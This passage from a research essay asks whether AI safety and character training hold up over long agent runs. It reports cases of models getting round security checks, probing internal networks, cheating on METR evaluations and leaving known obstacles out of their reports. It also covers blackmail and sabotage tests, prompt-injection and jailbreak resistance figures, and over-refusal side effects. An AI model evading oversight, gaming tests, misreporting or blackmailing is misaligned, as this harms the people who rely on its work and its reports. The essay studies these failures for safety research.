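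Better memory would probably not have prevented the second incident, since the model said that it was avoiding the security check. The first incident is harder to classify. The model may have lost track of the instruction about Slack, or it may have remembered both instructions and followed the wrong one.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored other computers on the internal network without a good reason, and in another it tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop.

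This kind of replay mainly measures the monitor. The result would look the same if the model misbehaved just as often as before but the monitor caught it. All the situations came from failures that OpenAI had already noticed. OpenAI also reports that it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but this is hard to interpret without the number of runs.

### Persistence as a rival explanation

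OpenAI's explanation is that its previous models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, whereas the new one often kept trying. This explanation has little to do with the length of OpenAI's safety training.

Suppose two agents differ only in when they stop, and each attempt to get past a restriction has a constant 1% chance of success, as in the simplest model of accumulating risk. The agent that gives up after three attempts gets through in 3% of runs. The agent that tries every thirty seconds for an hour makes 120 attempts and gets through in 70% of runs.

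Counting only successful attempts to get around a restriction also misses the main failure, which is that the agent tried at all. If short safety training does not cover long runs, we would expect the agent to respect a restriction at step 5 but try to get around it at step 300. If the cause is persistence, we would expect it to try at either step. A developer could test these explanations by placing the same obstacle early and late in the same jobs and running both the persistent model and an older one.

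Both explanations may be partly right. A developer who rewards a model for finishing long tasks is likely to make it more persistent. Safety training that consists mostly of chats gives the model few examples of stopping at an obstacle and asking for permission. The remedy would then be to train the model on episodes with obstacles, and these could be fairly short. An episode in which the agent meets a restriction at its third step and reports back to the user would teach the relevant behaviour.

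Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raises the same problem of interpretation. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR found that this model broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model it had evaluated. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and at over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Cheating on short tasks would hardly have changed the estimate, so much of the cheating probably happened on long ones. But long tasks are usually harder, and cheating helps a model more when it can't solve a task honestly.

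OpenAI reported that, on coding tasks taken from its own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.25% of cases did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI attributed this to the model being too eager to finish and reading instructions too permissively, and it advised users to supervise the model, "particularly over long trajectories".

The one-in-400 rate is per task, so we can't tell from it whether the risk per step rises during a run. Transformer doesn't quote a breakdown by step.

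### What OpenAI tests now

OpenAI gives more attention to whole runs in its later documents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model OpenAI released in September, describes several tests that involve more than one reply. In one, an automated attacker makes up to n attempts to get harmful help, adapting to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it resists all n. This test measures the total risk over many attempts, which is what a user of a long-running agent cares about. OpenAI reports an improvement over earlier models and says that Astra resists such attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol "across longer trajectories".

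The card also gives a per-query figure for malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files that an agent reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. If an agent met ten of them in one run and the outcomes were independent, at least one attack would succeed in about 32% of runs at the old rate and 2% at the new one.

Both tests involve an attacker, whereas the coding agent works for a well-meaning programmer. A closer match is a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In it, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is also by task, not by step. OpenAI later revised the card to stress that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

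Newer models have not clearly improved on this. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly tests of agents' work, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. These omissions matter more in long runs, because a programmer who comes back after 400 steps may read only the final report.

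OpenAI also uses measures to limit the damage when a model misbehaves. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model can move from research to internal use and then to the public. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. It introduced many of these measures after its agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The measures are useful whether or not longer training would make agents safer, but they provide no evidence on whether it would.

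OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives the fullest account of its methods. Besides fixed tests for known problems, the company uses auditor agents, which change a task repeatedly to find what makes a model misbehave. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI says it is still extending its fixed tests to longer interactions.

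Models may also behave differently because they notice they are in a test. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and it means a test can make a model look worse than it is. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remain useful for comparing models.

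The best method for studying the effect of session length is to have models continue recorded sessions. OpenAI gives different models the same context from real use and lets each continue, while another model simulates the tools' responses. A developer could start some continuations early in a session and others late, and compare how often the model breaks a rule. The simulated responses may contain inconsistencies that reveal the test. The tested model also continues from a history written by another model, and the fund experiments suggest that it may copy that model's habits, careful or careless.

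## Whether training character carries over better than training refusals

Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection when nobody asks for anything harmful, as in several of the failures in long agent runs. Developers hope that character-based training will protect better, because it teaches the model why some actions are wrong.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, lies between training character and training refusals. The developer gives a model a written safety policy with each request and has it reason about which parts apply before it answers. The developer then removes the policy and trains the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without seeing it.

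| Approach | Example of a training text | What the coding agent could use at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-pattern training | A request for a program that steals passwords, then a refusal | Nothing, unless someone asks for harm |
| Deliberative alignment | The same request, then reasoning about the policy on malware, then a refusal | A policy clause, if one covers live customer data |
| Character-based training | An engineer's question about a power grid, then advice with reasons | A reason to leave risky decisions to the people responsible |

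The power grid example comes from Anthropic's training data. A security architect complains that staff must approve any automatic defence affecting more than 10% of the network, and that attackers exploit the delay. The architect asks whether the limit should be 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to pick a number, because people who know the grid should make that decision. It asks why an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests approving some defences in advance.

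### Why reasons might work at any step

A model trained on refusals may learn to refuse only early in a short context, but a reason for acting safely applies throughout a run. If the coding agent leaves the live database alone because customers could lose data that nobody can restore, that reason still applies at step 300.

However, the agent has to think of the reason. Fu and colleagues found that a model could work out a harmful aim from scattered hints without recognising it as harmful, and a failed test is even less likely to prompt thoughts about ethics. Character training could also produce a limited rule of its own, such as "reason carefully when a user describes a dilemma", which wouldn't apply to the coding agent because nobody describes a dilemma to it.

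Explicit rules are also easier to check. A program can search a log for writes to the live database, but deciding whether an agent acted with integrity requires a judge. This advantage depends on clear rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested 12 leading models on cases where principles conflict and found contradictions and ambiguities in developers' written specifications. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should report how closely their models follow these specifications. Developers could report this more easily for a spending limit than for a trait such as honesty.

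### Resisting a temptation and explaining why

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop the blackmail it had found in Claude 4, whose safety data was mostly chats. Kutasov and colleagues began with training scenarios much like the tests. In these scenarios, an AI system has a strong goal and could reach it unethically, such as by sabotaging a competitor, but it resists in every training transcript. They measured misalignment as the average over three tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

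| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resists (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar transcripts with more ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| A larger set of these (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

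To get answers with more ethical reasoning, the researchers added an instruction when they generated the answers, then removed it before training. In the best version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its doubts and leave final decisions to people. In one answer generated without the instruction, an AI that inspects ships mostly discusses vessel safety and says briefly that it won't sabotage a rival. In another answer, generated with the instruction, an AI facing an unfair performance comparison lists its obligations and decides to object openly instead of falsifying the data.

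The AI makes the same choice in both sets of transcripts, so the fall from 15% to 3% is good evidence that explanations matter. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, because the results were similar when the researchers cut some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each. But this is not a direct comparison with refusal-pattern training, because even the plain transcripts contained some reasons and no user in them asks for harm. Changes other than adding reasons can also help, since the researchers report a larger fall in misalignment when the training text included an instruction to pursue goals ruthlessly before well-behaved answers.

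In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user wants to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant helps them think it through. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. (The post's introduction puts the resulting rate of misbehaviour at zero, but its later comparisons imply about 1%.) The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader safety assessment. Training on the test-like scenarios had not reduced misbehaviour in the company's automated audits, which suggests that what the model learned was partly specific to the test.

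Claude wrote the advice in several stages. It invented scenarios based on sections of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and character it wants Claude to have. It drafted each user's question and improved it, then wrote an answer. Finally, it reread the conversation and rewrote the answer to fit the relevant section of the constitution. When Claude skipped improving the questions, the misalignment rate rose only to 2%, which is within the margin of error. When it skipped the final rewrite, the rate rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

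Putting ethical dilemmas into a chat therefore does little by itself, and the quality of the answers matters a lot. The experiment doesn't show whether the rewriting helped by improving the reasons, by bringing the answers closer to the constitution, or both.

The model also improved faster on the three tests when the researchers mixed in the chat environments with unused tools and more varied instructions. This gain came from variety and had little to do with character. The researchers call the effect small but significant in their results, but substantial in their introduction.

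### Teaching character through documents

Anthropic also taught a base model the constitution before any chat training, using synthetic document fine-tuning. Claude wrote large numbers of blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution. Anthropic then trained the model on these texts as if they were more pretraining data, followed by a small amount of ordinary chat training.

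The researchers turned some of the documents into conversations where a user asks about the assistant's values and it replies with the same information. Models remembered the constitution better after training on documents than on conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

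Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the table above because these models had much less safety training and the figure covers only blackmail. Documents with fewer stories had less effect. About 12,000 stories of AIs with good "mental health" cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories show how a character handles criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation, and they describe its reasons as well as its actions. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

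The models did not fully adopt the character. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Together with the earlier finding that the name Claude made a model behave better, this suggests that a model can know a character well without always acting as it.

### What later training leaves intact

Character training can help in long runs only if its effects survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues trained four copies of a small Claude model. One copy got only general chat and agent data. The other three were trained on the constitution documents first, and then each on a different set: general data, chats about harmlessness, or chats about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmlessness. The benefits of the documents and the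 high-quality chats persisted, and the models trained on the documents ended up better than the one that wasn't.

The reinforcement learning in that study had the same aim as the documents, so it was an easy test of whether the documents' effect would last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a harder test. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, on 340 million tokens about AIs that make good choices. A second copy trained on the same amount of text about AIs that make bad choices, and a third trained on neither. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

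The documents changed the models' answers to questions that closely resembled the documents. But in agent tests, including ones for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three copies had about the same average score. In chat tests, both sets of documents, even the one about badly behaved AIs, led to equal or better behaviour than no documents. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may have made the topic more prominent for the model, whatever the AIs in the documents chose to do.

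Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) also found in *Alignment midtraining for animals* that later training can erase such gains. They used documents to teach a model concern for animals, but the model's advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

These results don't refute Anthropic's, because OpenAI's documents described choices in invented scenarios instead of one character in detail, and its models weren't also trained on chats that put the lesson into practice. But the results make it doubtful that documents alone would protect the coding agent, whose practice on long runs comes mostly from reinforcement learning on tasks. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

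### Model spec midtraining

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026; not the group that developed TRACE) compares document training with a form of deliberative alignment. Its method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model reads synthetic documents about its model spec, the developer's written description of how it should behave.

They first used a toy example to test whether the documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous data. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same chats about cheese, in which the assistant prefers, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these tastes by a preference for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by support for America. The first copy then preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion,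 while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

This is relevant because several rules can fit the same safety data. If earlier documents can make a model generalise from cheese to affordability, they might also make it learn "avoid harmful actions" instead of "refuse early in a short context". The cheese experiment doesn't test that, because neither value involves context length.

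To test safety, the researchers used an agent that handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning used only conversations with one request and one reply.

| Misalignment rate | Before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | Documents and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
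| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to these results. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning without written reasoning also did better than fine-tuning with written reasoning, so the models did not need to see reasoning in every example.

The comparison favours the new method in some ways. The spec explains why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, so the documents prepared the model for the temptation in the test. Those documents also added 41 million tokens of training that the other models did not get. The baseline copies the supervised part of deliberative alignment but leaves out its reinforcement learning. According to a reply in the comments on *Model Spec Midtraining*, the models in this test had already had chat training, whereas the method is normally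 applied before it.

The advantage also depends on the amount of data. Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With the documents, Qwen3-32B needed only about a tenth as many examples with written reasoning to reach the same result. At the largest sizes, though, fine-tuning with reasoning caught up, and the results for both methods came close to zero. The methods may become equally good with enough data, or the test may become too easy to show a difference. Each size had only one training run.

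A further experiment compared explaining a spec's rules with adding more of them, using three versions built on the same five rules. One stated the rules without explanation, one explained the values behind them, and one split them into many subrules, making it as long as the version with explanations. Both longer versions led to less misalignment than the rules alone.

Explanations did more than subrules to reduce how often the model reinterpreted its safety policy to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 2% and 0%. The difference may matter more in long runs, because an agent that has worked on a problem for hours has had more time to build a case for an exception. But the experiment also supports detailed specs in general, and a developer could use both subrules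 and explanations.

### Characters over several turns

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the character training that companies use. They gave three small models 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. Each persona starts with about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to be honest about its limits. A larger model answers as the persona, and the small model learns to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then writes 10,000 reflections on its character, holds 2,000 conversations with itself, and trains on the results.

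The researchers told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A classifier then tried to identify each model's persona from its answer. On average, character training held up better than standing instructions or steering, which changes a model's internal state as it runs.

In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual style and the trained model had to continue. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, was between 0.86 and 0.95 after full character training, and between 0.66 and 0.84 without the reflections and self-conversations. Although agents have been found to copy the behaviour in their histories, the trained models mostly kept their own character after a reply that lacked it. But the history contained only one such reply, and the test measured whether they kept traits such as sarcasm, not whether they followed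 safety rules. In one of the paper's examples, models with five different personas all refuse to help a user buy steroids and differ only in how they phrase the refusal. The method can also make a malicious character more stable.

Google DeepMind tried Anthropic's methods on Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model. It trained the model on single-reply advice and then tested it in four unfamiliar settings. In one, the model played a therapist whose client had worsening delusions, and in another, an auditor kept changing tactics over five turns to try to make it violate a trait. The advice training improved behaviour in all four tests, slightly in some and significantly in others, while document training helped in most. Anthropic's results are more credible because another company found similar benefits.

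The same work shows how a model can apply a trait too broadly. Google DeepMind's researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, but accidentally taught it to do so even for "What is 1+1?", although each training example was reasonable by itself. Their early models could also list the desired traits before they reliably showed them.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) make the closest comparison of character and refusal over longer contexts in *Constitutional adapters*. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on advice and stories based on Claude's constitution. To remove the effects of style and format, they subtracted a second adapter trained on similar texts about careful work, with no ethical content. They compared this with refusal steering, which pushes the model's internal state in the direction that distinguishes requests it refuses from those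 it accepts.

They then placed varying amounts of text from old books between the standing instructions and a jailbreak, a request written to get around safety training. Instructions to behave safely worked well in short contexts, but with enough filler the model did worse than with no instructions. Refusal steering and the constitutional adapters both stayed effective. On this evidence, changes to the model work better in long contexts than instructions do. Refusal-pattern training also changes the model, so the result only slightly favours training character.

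The advantage was larger in conversations where an attacker gradually led up to a harmful request. The combined adapters raised the share of attacks the model resisted by about 30 percentage points, more than three times the gain from refusal steering. They also almost eliminated leaks in a simulated email task. Training on blocked and successful attacks, which the researchers tried first, did not carry over well to new kinds of attack.

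However, refusal steering is only a simple substitute for refusal training, and the main results come from a model with 4 billion parameters. Effects in three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable. The adapters also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused by 10 to 18 percentage points and made it less successful at coding and using tools, which would be a serious drawback in a coding agent.

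Two other papers suggest how character may weaken over time. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises work on persona drift, a model's gradual departure from its intended personality. Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. In newer work, models drifted most when the conversation turned to the model's own nature or the user was vulnerable, neither of which is typical of debugging. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a situation more like repeated test failures. When a user kept rejecting its work, a model stopped writing in the first person late in the conversation and called itself "this unit". The paper reports this from some conversations and does not give a measured rate.

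The longest test of a persona is in *OSPD* (2026), a role-play study. Supervised fine-tuning alone did not make the persona last, as models scored 82 for consistency at 10 turns and 60 at 60 turns. A method that trained models on their own conversations of up to 40 turns scored 88 at 10 turns and 83 at 60. Part of the gain may come from training on longer conversations and part from letting the models practise on their own output, as DAgger does for robots. The personas were roles in a dialogue, and the test did not measure safety.

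### How long the training texts and tests were

Character training, too, mostly uses short texts.

| Study | Texts that taught the character | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Stories of about 2,500 tokens; one sample of advice has about 1,100 | A temptation in a scenario like the training scenarios, which average 3,000 tokens |
| Google DeepMind | Advice in a single reply | Five turns in the audits |
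| Maiya and colleagues | Single replies and ten-turn conversations | Up to two turns |
| Lowet and Kurzeja | Documents of about 2,500 tokens | Several turns with an attacker, or filler from books |
| *OSPD* | Conversations of up to 40 turns | 60 turns of role-play |

The documents in the American version of the cheese experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining* are 2,430 to 21,400 characters long, or very roughly 600 to 5,000 tokens. The longest is only about as long as ten steps of the coding agent. Li and colleagues describe their email test as long-context work, but they mean long compared with single replies.

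The tests in the first two rows show that a character learned in chat can affect how a model acts when it has tools and faces a dilemma itself. They test a change of situation rather than a longer run. That is still valuable, since all seven models that Sun and colleagues tested were least safe at the start of their agent work, before any history had built up. But if Anthropic's scenarios are about as long as the similar ones it used for training, the model reaches the dilemma after the equivalent of six steps. We can't infer from a low blackmail rate there what the model would do after 400 steps.

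Character training could make long runs safer by lowering the failure rate at each step, even if it wears off as quickly as refusal training. If it cut a constant per-step failure rate from 0.001 to 0.0001, the chance of at least one violation in 400 steps would fall from 33% to 4%.

### A comparison that would decide the matter

To find out which training carries over better, a developer could combine matched training data with the earlier design that places the same decision at different steps:

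1. Take one base model and make several copies. Train some on refusals, some on reasoning from a written policy, some on character and some on neutral text. Train at least four copies of each kind with different random starting conditions.
2. Base all the training texts on the same situations and have the same model write them. The assistant should make the same choice in each version, so that only the explanation differs.
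3. Give every copy the same reinforcement learning on coding tasks, because the character has to survive it.
4. Let each copy work on the same long jobs, and introduce the same decision at steps 5, 50 and 400. Use both a harmful request and a tempting shortcut, such as a forbidden write to the live database.
5. Repeat the test with a shared history that none of the copies wrote, and include harmless decisions to detect excessive caution.

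Step 4 needs both decisions. Refusal training prepares a model for the harmful request but hardly at all for the shortcut, so a test with only the shortcut would favour character training. The shared history in step 5 shows whether a copy does better because it resists the effects of a long context or because it writes itself a more careful history.

Matching the data is hard because the examples differ in length. Harmless examples in HH-RLHF average about 150 tokens, while the power grid conversation has about 1,100. With 3 million tokens for each approach, the developer could use about 20,000 such refusals but only 2,700 such conversations. One solution is to lengthen the refusals by adding practical help but no ethical reasons.

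The results would have to show how each copy's failure rate changes, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Copy | Failures at step 5 | Failures at step 400 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on refusals | 4% | 12% | The rate triples |
| Trained on character, result A | 1% | 3% | Safer throughout, but weakens at the same relative rate |
| Trained on character, result B | 1% | 1% | Safer and carries over better |
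| Trained on character, result C | 1% | 8% | Safer at both steps, but carries over worse |

Such a test would need more runs than a test of a single model. Suppose both copies fail 1% of the time at step 5, and by step 400 one fails 2% of the time while the other still fails 1%. With the same error limits as before, detecting the difference between these changes takes about 3,900 independent runs per copy at each step, compared with 2,300 to detect the rise in one model.

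The developer could also train some copies on long texts, to see whether character lasts longer when the model learns it over a whole run. But 3 million tokens would make only 15 trajectories as long as the coding agent's, too few to cover many kinds of situation. 85 million tokens would make 425, a more reasonable number, but the short versions would then need 85 million tokens as well.
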